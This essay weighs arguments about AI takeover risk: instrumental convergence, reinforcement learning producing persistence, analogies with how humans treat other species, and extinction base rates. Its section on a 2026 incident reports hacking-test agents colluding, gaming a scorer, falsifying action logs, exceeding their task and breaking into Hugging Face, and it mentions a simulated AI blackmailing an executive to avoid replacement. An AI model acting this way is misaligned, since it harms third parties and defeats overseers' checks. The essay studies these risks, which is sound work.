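Boudry's better point, about the first step, is that nothing about intelligence requires an AI to pursue one goal in every situation. He advises developers to give AI only conditional, temporary goals, and to add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero. That would help if it worked, but developers' training methods might produce something other than what they aim for.

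He also quotes Steven Pinker's joke that women are an advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer. In a footnote, though, Boudry concedes that women also want to stay alive and won't let others tamper with their goals. Instrumental convergence predicts both of these as intermediate goals, so the joke counts against the idea that intelligence brings a lust for power, but not against the coffee argument.

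Boudry quotes two further objections from Eric Drexler, a technologist who expects advanced AI to consist of many separate services. Drexler argues that developers select parameters, designs and training procedures, so whole AI systems do not face pressure to survive. He also argues that a product that looks like a single AI may be dozens of models that start up for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. If so, no part of the system would run long enough to have a long-term project to protect.

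Grace asks how goal-directed an AI would have to be before it became dangerous. A perfect maximiser, at one extreme, always does whatever best promotes its goal. It would try to control anything that could affect the outcome, but no real machine could do the necessary calculations. A thermostat is at the other extreme. A slightly better thermostat might also open and close the windows, and a far more capable one might buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace thinks many useful machines could stay near the harmless end. A household robot might keep the house tidy using a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, move north", without looking for surprising new ways to do so.

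Some theorists expect an AI to become more of a maximiser by itself, because inconsistent preferences would leave it worse off and it would correct them. Grace doubts that every correction would help. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it tries to remove one conflict by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

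She also expects customers to prefer less single-minded machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she adds that the market would still accept more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm would fall on people other than the customers.

### Persistence without natural selection

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. In one such version, an AI can be dangerous without being a perfect maximiser, as long as it pursues a goal persistently and capably enough to get past the people in its way.

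Another reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Séb Krier of Google had criticised its scenarios for assuming that advanced AI would have drives of its own. The group answered that people inside AI companies talk about a model's motivations because doing so helps them predict what it will do. Boudry thinks this misses Krier's point, which was that an AI's goals may not be coherent enough for us to treat it as a single agent. But I think prediction is the right test of coherence too. If assuming that an AI is pursuing some goal lets us correctly predict what it does over several days and in unfamiliar settings, calling the goal a mere target does not make the AI safer.

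The most important reply is that training could produce such persistence without the competition between copies that the selection version needs. Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI agents, could do it like this:

1. Developers give a model a long task and let it make many attempts.
2. A grader, often an automatic one, scores each attempt.
3. The training process adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to do whatever it did in the attempts that scored well.
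4. Attempts that stop at the first difficulty score nothing, while attempts that try another route sometimes succeed.
5. Over many tasks, the model becomes less likely to give up, including on tasks it has never seen.

A dog that sometimes gets food by begging learns to keep begging, though its genes stay the same. In this account, evolution made the dog able to learn, but people made it persistent by rewarding its begging. If the grader also rewards cheating it fails to detect, the model may learn to cheat persistently.

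### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. For each task, an agent had to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

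Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*:

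1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.
3. They had also read the research paper describing the test, and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They began looking for ways to fool it, including falsifying the records of their own actions.
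4. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Another wave of agents joined over the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack.
5. The agents had gained control of several parts of Hugging Face's systems by the time the company locked them out on 13 July.

None of this improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed on the first night.

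METR found that most of the agents focused more on how the scorer worked than on looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, the aim Fortune (2026) had reported in July. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR counted the aims that appeared in the reasoning they wrote before acting.

| Aim | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
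| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the 100 were aimed mainly at the scorer, and about 30 mainly at finding solutions or other agents' records. These numbers are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the agents' reasoning and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag.

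The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for something useful, not to harm the company, so it was more like the wetland than the wolves. But they did treat the scorer and various security checks as obstacles. After OpenAI wiped an earlier message board in early July, new agents built another within days. When Hugging Face rejected requests from OpenAI's servers, agents sent them through a rented computer that they had also broken into.

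The agents mostly ignored humans. Wijk and colleagues found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people rather than automatic checks. The clearest cases were misleading descriptions that agents attached to malicious code. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent did refuse to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third, which had gained access to somebody's email account, asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent obeyed. So instructions could restrain the agents, but this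 one came from another agent that was probably hacking Hugging Face itself.

### Imitation or pursuit?

In a well-known simulation, Anthropic's Claude played an email assistant and threatened to reveal an executive's affair when its employer planned to replace it. Boudry, who thinks AI models only imitate deceptive people, points out that the story contained heavy hints, such as colleagues who wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. He argues that a model that has learned from human writing continues such a story as a human author might. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die*, he adds that an AI can be risky without meaning what it writes, and that this behaviour is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email or bank accounts.

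Some of what the agents wrote in July fits this explanation. They greeted the message board with "OH MY GOD!", urged one another to keep promises, and discussed self-sacrifice in language that could have come from a war film. But nobody had given them a story about rogue AI to continue, and imitating human drama does not explain how they found new flaws in Hugging Face's software or why they kept working on the same problem for days.

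OpenAI's findings about training are even harder to explain by imitation alone. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack, and found that elaborate cheating became more common as training went on. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run, perhaps because the developers had trained agents to cooperate on other tasks. The model may have learned these ideas from human writing, but reinforcement learning seems to have made it more likely to act on them.

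### Whose predictions fit the evidence?

Instrumental convergence predicts that agents with different goals will seek the same resources. The agents in July had different tasks, but hundreds of them gathered credentials, computing access and internet connections that might help with any task. OpenAI reports that some stopped considering their own tasks and worked on whatever would make the group more capable.

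The agents showed much less interest in staying switched on. Some recruited others for experiments that could end the recruits' runs, and several volunteered. One volunteer still had a very large budget of computing time, but concluded that its task was probably lost and that the group would gain more from the experiment's results. This fits the coffee argument, in which survival is only a means and an agent should give it up once it stops helping. It also supports Boudry's claim that today's AI has no instinct for self-preservation, since such an instinct would have made the agents harder to recruit.

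Boudry's description of programmed goals as narrow and short-sighted fits less well. The agents were trying to do something narrow, pass a test, but their methods extended across several companies. The incident also casts doubt on his rule for shutdown. The test instructions had warned the agents that they would fail if they used any flaw except the intended one, and many responded by trying to hide what they had done from the scorer. An AI that would lose its reward for resisting shutdown might likewise learn to resist in ways that nobody noticed.

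Drexler was right that a system need not be one unified agent. The group consisted of separate, temporary agents that sometimes got in each other's way, but their joint project outlasted many of them. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another with a larger budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. A system of short-lived parts can therefore pursue a goal for longer than any of its parts exists, as a company can keep building a bridge after its first engineers retire.

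The evidence for Grace's view is mixed. In one of her sketches of a safer future, AI systems run businesses and campaigns but rarely do anything shocking, and the events of July don't fit that sketch. But OpenAI deactivated the model that had caused most of the trouble and restricted access to it, which is the kind of response she expects when an AI's side effects do its developer too much harm. Some of the harm fell on someone else first, as she also expected.

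Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thinks the incident was more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier. She thinks that agents which had put the same effort into fooling humans could have hidden much better. They might then have secretly kept copies of themselves running inside an AI company and recruited later, more capable models. One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. That may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because this is the situation that the instrumental convergence argument is about. However, Cotra's "half of the way" has no clear meaning as a measurement, and she does not show that the remaining steps would be as easy as the first ones.

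The incident involved one company's models in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and many of the tasks may have had no solution, so it cannot show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary work. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR has called for independent investigators to examine both questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

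It also provides little evidence about an AI with a goal that lasts beyond its task. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test or help others pass it, and a few that lost access to Hugging Face noted this and waited. Others broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they remained active until 19 July. Developers are now training agents for longer projects, in which staying switched on and keeping control of resources would be more useful. Nobody yet knows whether those agents will be as willing to end their own runs as some were in July, or whether they would do so if a human asked.

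## Does human treatment of other species show how AI would treat humans?

People have bred some species in enormous numbers, protected others at great expense, crowded out many more without much thought, and deliberately wiped out a few. If an AI with long-term goals became too powerful to stop, the comparison with animals suggests that it would treat humans as people have treated other species, which could mean any of these things.

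### Gorillas, cattle and whales

Even gorillas, which gave Russell's "gorilla problem" its name, have not died out, though their numbers have fallen. Most are western lowland gorillas. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that there were about 362,000 of these in 2013, and that hunting, disease and forest loss were reducing the number by 2.7 per cent a year. If that rate has continued, roughly 250,000 are left.

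Mountain gorillas are far rarer, but counts in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa rose from 254 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. Martha Robbins and colleagues found in 2011 that this growth took unusual effort. Groups that people visited and guarded every day had grown by 4.1 per cent a year, while groups without daily contact had shrunk by 0.7 per cent a year. Tourists help pay for the guards, and Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for an hour with the animals.

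By weight, the mammals that people farm have done best. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, arrived at these totals:

| Group | Mass (million tonnes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | not given |
| Humans | 390 | not given |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 20–80 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 13–38 |

Wild land mammals have a combined mass of about 3 kilograms per person on Earth. Cattle alone make up 38 per cent of all mammal mass, slightly more than humans, according to Our World in Data's breakdown of these figures.

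According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. The wild total has since more than halved. The total mass of marine mammals fell by about 70 per cent, but only about 2 per cent of their species died out. People can evidently eliminate most of a group's mass without driving many of its species extinct, so this record points to displacement more than to extinction.

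Cattle are numerous because they are useful to people, but their usefulness has given them no control over their lives. Farmers usually slaughter beef cattle before the age of three, though the animals can live to twenty. Usefulness also failed to save the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, which died out in Poland in 1627. People wanted milk, meat and pulling power, and domestic cattle, which were tamer, supplied them better.

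Protection has brought back some species that people had nearly destroyed. Whalers reduced the humpback whales of the western South Atlantic from about 27,000 to about 450. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that the population had recovered to roughly 25,000 by 2019.

Bald eagles recovered from harm that people caused as a side effect of farming. Farmers sprayed the insecticide DDT on their crops, it built up in fish, and eagles that ate the fish laid eggs with shells too thin to survive. In 1963 the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii had 417 known nesting pairs. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and by 2019 there were about 71,400 pairs. Farmers had other insecticides, so the ban cost them fairly little.

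### The 1973 polar bear agreement

Humans have treated polar bears in both ways at once. After the Second World War, hunters began to use aircraft, icebreakers and snowmobiles, and by the 1960s scientists feared that they were killing too many bears. Nobody knew how many bears there were, and guesses ranged from 5,000 to 25,000 (Larsen and Stirling 2009, *The Agreement on the Conservation of Polar Bears*).

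In November 1973 Canada, Denmark, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to ban the hunting, killing and capture of polar bears. Their *Agreement on the Conservation of Polar Bears* (IUCN Polar Bear Specialist Group, 1973) makes exceptions for science, conservation, the protection of other wildlife, and local people who hunt by traditional methods. It also prohibits hunting from aircraft and large motor vessels, unless the prohibition conflicts with a country's own laws.

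The bears benefited, although concern for them was not the only motive. Larsen, who worked on the preparations, recalls a private dinner before the talks at which the head of the Soviet delegation said the Soviets were not particularly worried about the animals, which their country had protected since 1956. He said they wanted the world to recognise that the five countries had rights over the Arctic and its resources.

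The Polar Bear Range States report in *The 1973 Agreement on the Conservation of Polar Bears* that they have largely eliminated overhunting under the agreement and that some depleted populations have grown.

In 1973 the five governments promised "appropriate action" to protect polar bears' ecosystems, but they gave little thought to the climate or melting ice. Norway had hoped for a much wider agreement, with large protected areas and rules for other Arctic animals. Soviet and American officials rejected the idea before the talks began, and a second attempt failed in 1981. By 2009 the parties were discussing global warming, but The New York Times (2009) reported that they could not deal with it without worldwide cooperation.

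In *Species Status Assessment for the Polar Bear (Ursus maritimus)*, a 2023 report for the US Fish and Wildlife Service, Woodruff, Mangipane and Gustine project that polar bear numbers will have fallen greatly by 2045–55 wherever the ice melts completely in summer, even if emissions are low. They think recovery is unlikely unless governments deal with the warming.

The countries that signed the agreement and stopped the hunters cared just as much about polar bears when they burned oil. But stopping the hunters was much easier than giving up oil, because few people made a living from shooting bears and five governments controlled the bears' whole range.

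### Eradication on purpose

People have rarely tried to wipe out a species everywhere, and their main targets have been diseases. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Health workers traced cases and vaccinated the people around them until the virus stopped spreading, and the last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, was declared eradicated in 2011. Two laboratories still keep samples of smallpox, partly for research.

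Farmers have also tried to get rid of animals that threatened their livestock. Tasmanian farmers blamed the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, for killing sheep, and the government paid 2,184 bounties for thylacines between 1888 and 1909. It gave the species legal protection in July 1936, 59 days before the last known thylacine died in Hobart zoo.

Wolves had a similar reputation but a much larger range. People wiped them out in Britain and most of the United States, but wolves survived elsewhere. That allowed Americans to bring them back to Yellowstone later, when attitudes had changed and few farmers had any experience of wolves.

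### What decided each outcome

Four things account for most of these differences, and each has a counterpart in the case of AI.

| What mattered | Example | Between AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Cattle multiplied; horses declined once engines replaced them | AI needs human labour now, but automation could end that |
| Affection | Donors and tourists pay to guard mountain gorillas | Depends on what AI learns to care about |
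| Cost of sparing | Governments banned bear hunting but kept burning fuel | Small for an AI with resources to spare, larger for one in a race |
| Perceived threat | Farmers killed thylacines; doctors eradicated smallpox | Humans could switch an AI off or build a rival |

Humans are in a worse position than gorillas in one respect, because people could endanger an AI, while gorillas never endangered humanity as a whole. An AI that aimed to prevent interference would have a reason to disarm people, though not necessarily to kill them. However, humans could try to negotiate with an AI, which gorillas could not do with humans.

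### Would AI trade with humans?

Economists have a reason to expect that a party that is better at everything would still gain from trading with a weaker one. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817, the gains depend on how much of one thing each party gives up to produce another.

Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend a day writing programs or repairing machines.

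| | Programs in a day | Repairs in a day | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 20 | 5 programs |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a program |

The AI is 100 times as good as the person at programming and ten times as good at repairs. If they trade two programs for each repair, both are better off. The person spends a day doing two repairs and gets four programs, instead of the one they could have written in that time. The AI gets two repairs for four programs, instead of giving up ten to do the repairs itself.

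But suppose the person's food and housing cost the equivalent of three programs a day, which leaves one to spare. Then better robots let the AI do 100 repairs a day, so it could write only one program in the time a repair takes. It will pay no more than one program per repair, so the person can earn at most two a day. Trade would still benefit both sides at any price between half a program and one, but the person can no longer afford food and housing.

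The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in 2007 that when engines took over the work of Britain's horses, there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. People might avoid this if machines also made food cheap, though that would be difficult if the machines needed the same land and energy used to grow it. People can also own property and vote, which horses could not do.

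The principle also assumes that neither side can simply take what it wants. Pessimists often make this point by saying that people don't trade with ants, but Grace (2023) thinks they have the wrong explanation for why people don't. Ants could do useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing pests off crops, and carrying glue to cracks that people can't reach. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day. For perhaps $5, they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People can't get this work by force, since they could seize only dirt and crumbs from the ants.

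Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return. If they could, even a simple bargain, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, would save many ants from poison. AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not exist. Grace concedes that AI may one day do everything better than humans, but not necessarily at the same time as it becomes powerful. Even a party with no skills can trade by agreeing to get out of the way.

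Her argument is a good reply to the claim that a big difference in ability rules out trade, but it doesn't show that the trade would be fair. Horses understood very little of what people said, but people used harnesses and whips to make them work. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and used language to give them orders. Communication makes a bargain possible, but the weaker side also needs some way to refuse.

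### Would mercy be cheap?

An AI that had no use for humans might still spare them. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI which was completely indifferent to them would not. He gives several reasons:

1. Living things contain energy and materials that the AI could use. He quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".
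2. The AI would not have to choose between the Earth and the rest of the solar system, because it could use both.
3. If it surrounded the sun with machines to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze.
4. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever.

Soares expects trade to end when the AI can turn the matter in human bodies into a better trading partner. Farmers slowly did something similar when they replaced aurochs with cattle. He points out that the horses that remained after cars arrived were kept mostly because people like horses.

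Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the comments that Soares had not considered the quantities involved. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to lose by sparing humans, he argued, an AI would do so if it cared about them even slightly. A trillionth of humanity's resources is around $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many causes, including the environment and gods whose existence they doubt.

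A rough calculation supports his view that an AI would give up very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. In a 2024 essay on whether a superintelligence would do this, Yudkowsky pointed out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77, and that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. But Arnault's family and company did pledge €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame. He pays for things he cares about, so the example leaves open whether an AI would care about humans.

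Soares accepts this. His post is about an AI with no concern for humans, and he thinks that giving an AI even a little concern would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also doubts that a little would be enough. An AI might care about something resembling humans and build its own improved version of us, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Dog breeding is a small example. People love pugs but have bred them to have such flat faces that many struggle to breathe.

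Christiano is not very optimistic either. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at nearer 50 per cent than 99 per cent, and listed three ways it could happen that he thought likelier than complete indifference:

- AI systems might fight one another, and the one that stopped to protect humans could lose.
- A relatively weak AI might kill people, or carry out threats against them, because it had no safer way to win.
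- An AI might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as a giant data centre on this particular planet, or it might dislike people.

The first has a precedent in whaling. After 1946 whaling nations set a total catch for the Antarctic each season but at first did not divide it among themselves, so their fleets raced to kill as many whales as they could before reaching the limit. Slowing down together would have preserved the whales and, in time, the industry. A captain who slowed down alone would have left more whales for everyone else. A competitor can therefore lose a lot by showing mercy, even when an undisputed winner could show the same mercy and lose almost nothing.

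The danger from rival superintelligences is a less convincing reason for an AI to kill everyone. Another participant in the discussion replied that the AI could assign several AI guards to each human using a tiny share of its resources. This would leave people alive but without control over their future.

Other commenters took an AI takeover seriously but disagreed widely about how likely it was to cause mass death. One first guessed that a misaligned AI takeover had a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people, then lowered the guess to about 20 per cent.

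People spend about $130 billion a year on protecting nature, according to one widely used estimate. That is about a tenth of a per cent of world output, or roughly a billion times the share in Christiano's example, yet species still die out. Many of them live where the people who would pay to save them don't know about the danger or don't control the land. A single well-informed AI would have neither problem, but a large number of competing systems might have both.

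### Can unequal powers coexist?

A more hopeful argument is that extinction is an unusual result when powerful parties meet. It goes as follows:

1. Parties with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. People need bees, keep away from jellyfish, and hardly ever think about plankton.
2. Conflict gets more expensive the longer it lasts, because the other side fights back. Even criminal gangs often find it cheaper to divide a city than to destroy each other.
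3. Greater ability makes it cheaper to kill a rival, but it also makes it cheaper to cooperate or stay away.
4. So there is no reason to expect superintelligence to make a catastrophe more likely than it has been in other encounters.

Mutualism can develop even where one species could eat the other. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk through herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues reported in 2015 that the wolves caught rodents in 67 per cent of attempts among geladas and 25 per cent on their own. A wolf that ate a baby monkey would risk losing a good hunting ground.

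The first step is flawed because we can only observe relationships that have lasted, which excludes those with extinct species such as moa. Counting every species that people ignore also makes indifference look safer than it is, because most of those species, such as plankton in the open ocean, live where people want little. Indifference does not protect an orangutan whose forest would make a good plantation.

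The history of mammals contradicts the third step more directly. Since the 1850s people have become far better at finding substitutes, growing food on less land and avoiding conflict with animals. But they have also become able to use much more of the planet, and the mass of wild mammals has more than halved, so greater ability did not affect the good and bad outcomes equally.

The threat of retaliation is a better basis for coexistence, but it works only while the weaker side can do serious damage. People could very easily harm today's AI systems. For a while, people might still be able to do some harm to systems slightly more capable than themselves, which would give both sides a reason to bargain.

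The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that law could protect people for longer. If many AI systems relied on property rights to deal with one another, robbing humans might endanger rules that all those systems needed. However, European settlers in North America had elaborate property law among themselves and still took most of the continent from people whose claims they chose not to recognise.

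### How much does human influence help?

The biggest difference between the two cases is that gorillas had no influence on what humans came to care about, whereas people choose what an AI learns from. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then reward them for answers that people approve of. Developers can also examine the result and try again, as a breeder can, though an AI may respond to selection very differently from a dog.

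Optimists think this helps a great deal. Humans pay to protect gorillas even though gorillas did not shape human values, so some concern for other creatures can develop without anyone designing it. An AI that had learned from human stories, laws and moral arguments would start much closer to human values than humans started to the interests of gorillas. Christiano says that preferences seem to form in messy ways, and he knows of no convincing account of AI that would justify confidence that it would not care about humans at all. If sparing people took as few of an AI's resources as he thinks, a little concern would be enough.

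Soares replies that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring. Even if it cared about something that usually accompanies human welfare, that thing might stop accompanying human welfare once the model had the power to pursue it to extremes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also learned from human writing, and they mostly ignored people.

The human writing that AI learns from also contains mixed lessons on how to treat the weak, including both arguments for kindness to animals and justifications for factory farms, bounties and the seizure of other people's land. An AI that learned human values perfectly, but placed itself above humans as humans place themselves above animals, might look after a few favourite people and farm or displace the rest. Developers would have to teach it to treat humans better than humans have treated most animals.

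Developers would also have to check that the AI had learned the lesson. People still control an AI when they test how it behaves towards them, so its good behaviour might be due to that control. Developers could learn more by putting it in charge of weaker AI systems or simulated people that had nothing to offer it, provided it did not realise it was being tested.

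## Can extinction rates supply a probability?

Nobody can yet say what an AI with power over humans would want. But an insurer can price a policy without knowing what a particular driver will do, by counting how often similar drivers crash. That frequency is a base rate, and those similar drivers are the reference class. People could likewise try to work out how often species die out and apply that rate to humans.

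It is hard to decide which cases count as similar. A 20-year-old woman who drives a sports car in a quiet village is a young driver, a woman, a villager and a sports-car owner, and each group has its own crash rate. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Insurers can manage this problem because they have data on millions of drivers and can check their predictions against the next year's claims. Extinction rates offer no such check on the risk from AI, because no earlier species built it.

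### What each class implies

Palaeontologists estimate from fossils that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A century is one ten-thousandth of that, so such a species has about a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction per century. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate twice as high, at two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species.

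Humanity's own survival gives another answer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a constant chance μ of ending the species each year, its chance of lasting that long would be:

P = e^(−200,000μ)

If the extinction rate were one in 14,000 a year, P would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, P would be about 10 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. The same 10 per cent test for the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01 per cent a century. The true rate could be far below all three limits.

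The genus has survived, but all of its species except one have died out. Five species, on one common way of dividing them, were alive about 100,000 years ago: modern humans, Neanderthals, Denisovans, and two small-bodied species from islands in Indonesia and the Philippines. Four of the five have gone. To turn a loss like this into a rate, we can use:

chance per century = 1 − (share surviving)^(1 ÷ number of centuries)

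One fifth of the species survived 1,000 centuries, which gives an extinction risk of 0.16 per cent per century. This is about 14 times the limit for the genus, though both figures come from the same fossils, because it is based on how many human species survived rather than on whether any did.

*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 80 recorded extinctions since 1500 among roughly 6,000 mammal species. That is 1.3 per cent in 5.2 centuries, or 0.26 per cent a century. About 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. Measured against the 29,400 species that *Vertebrates on the brink* evaluated, that is 1.5 per cent a century.

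The rate is higher again for large mammals that had never met people. North America lost 72 per cent of its genera, as Barnosky and colleagues found. If this took 10,000 years, the rate was 1.3 per cent a century, and if it took 3,000 years, 4.2 per cent. (The rate for species would be higher, because a genus survives if any of its species does.)

| Reference class | Calculation | Chance of extinction per century |
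|---|---|---|
| Typical mammal species | 100 ÷ 1,000,000 years | 0.01% |
| Humans, natural causes, near-certain limit | 100 ÷ 14,000 years | below 0.7% |
| Humans, natural causes, likely limit | 100 ÷ 87,000 years | below 0.1% |
| *Homo* species of the past 100,000 years | 4 of 5 lost in 1,000 centuries | 0.16% |
| Mammals since 1500 | 80 of 6,000 lost in 5.2 centuries | 0.26% |
| Vertebrates since 1900 | 543 of 29,400 lost in 1.2 centuries | 1.5% |
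| Large North American mammals after people arrived | 72% of genera lost in 30 to 100 centuries | 1.3–4.2% |

### Why the figures disagree

The highest figure in the table is about 400 times the lowest, though the arithmetic behind each is correct. The low figures describe natural causes, such as asteroids, volcanoes and slow changes in climate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they cannot give the same assurance about dangers that our ancestors never faced, so the low figures should not be used to estimate the risk from AI.

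The high figures assume that AI will stand to humans as humans stood to those animals, which is what the two sides disagree about. Suppose q is the probability that it will. A rough estimate of the chance of extinction per century is then:

q × 4.2% + (1 − q) × 0.01%

Multiplying 4.2 per cent by q gives about 0.04 per cent if q is 1 per cent, and 3.8 per cent if q is 90 per cent. The 4.2 per cent comes from the mammoth case, which provides no evidence about q.

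Even 4.2 per cent could be too low. It spreads the losses over 3,000 years because hunters on foot took that long to fill a continent and kill slow-breeding animals. If AI did comparable damage within a century, the figure for that century would be 72 per cent. On the other hand, humans are more numerous and widespread than any of the animals in the table. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment people live in, or leave survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and people would have to fail to respond in time.

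Judged by its own record alone, every extinct species had an extinction rate of zero until it died out. There were billions of passenger pigeons in 1800, and the last one died in 1914. This is a problem for the argument in *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a forum essay, that the base rate of human extinction is zero and so any estimate of the danger from technology should begin there.

People could also only observe a past in which humanity survived. If a thousand species like ours each had a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every century, about 135 would be left after 2,000 centuries. At 0.2 per cent, only about 18 would be left, but their members would see the same unbroken record of survival. This survivorship bias could make the natural risk look smaller than it is.

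Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this problem and concluded that it was unlikely to change their limits much. They found that the limits fitted evidence that does not depend in the same way on our own survival, such as how long other mammals and human relatives lasted and how often mass extinctions happened. That is a good answer for natural risks, but nobody can make the same comparison for AI, because there are no other species whose experience of it we could examine.

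### What AI researchers say

Another way to get a probability is to ask people who work on AI. The most recent large survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the accidents of 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

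The main question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes from the previous survey. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

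The middle half of the answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That overstates the disagreement a little, since three quarters of the researchers gave at least 1 per cent. But their answers are hard to compare with the extinction rates, because the question includes disempowerment and the main version sets no deadline.

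Wording can also change the answers a great deal. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two dates should be close, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why they are not. Answers about extinction seem steadier. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey asked about extinction or something similarly bad in four ways, and the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

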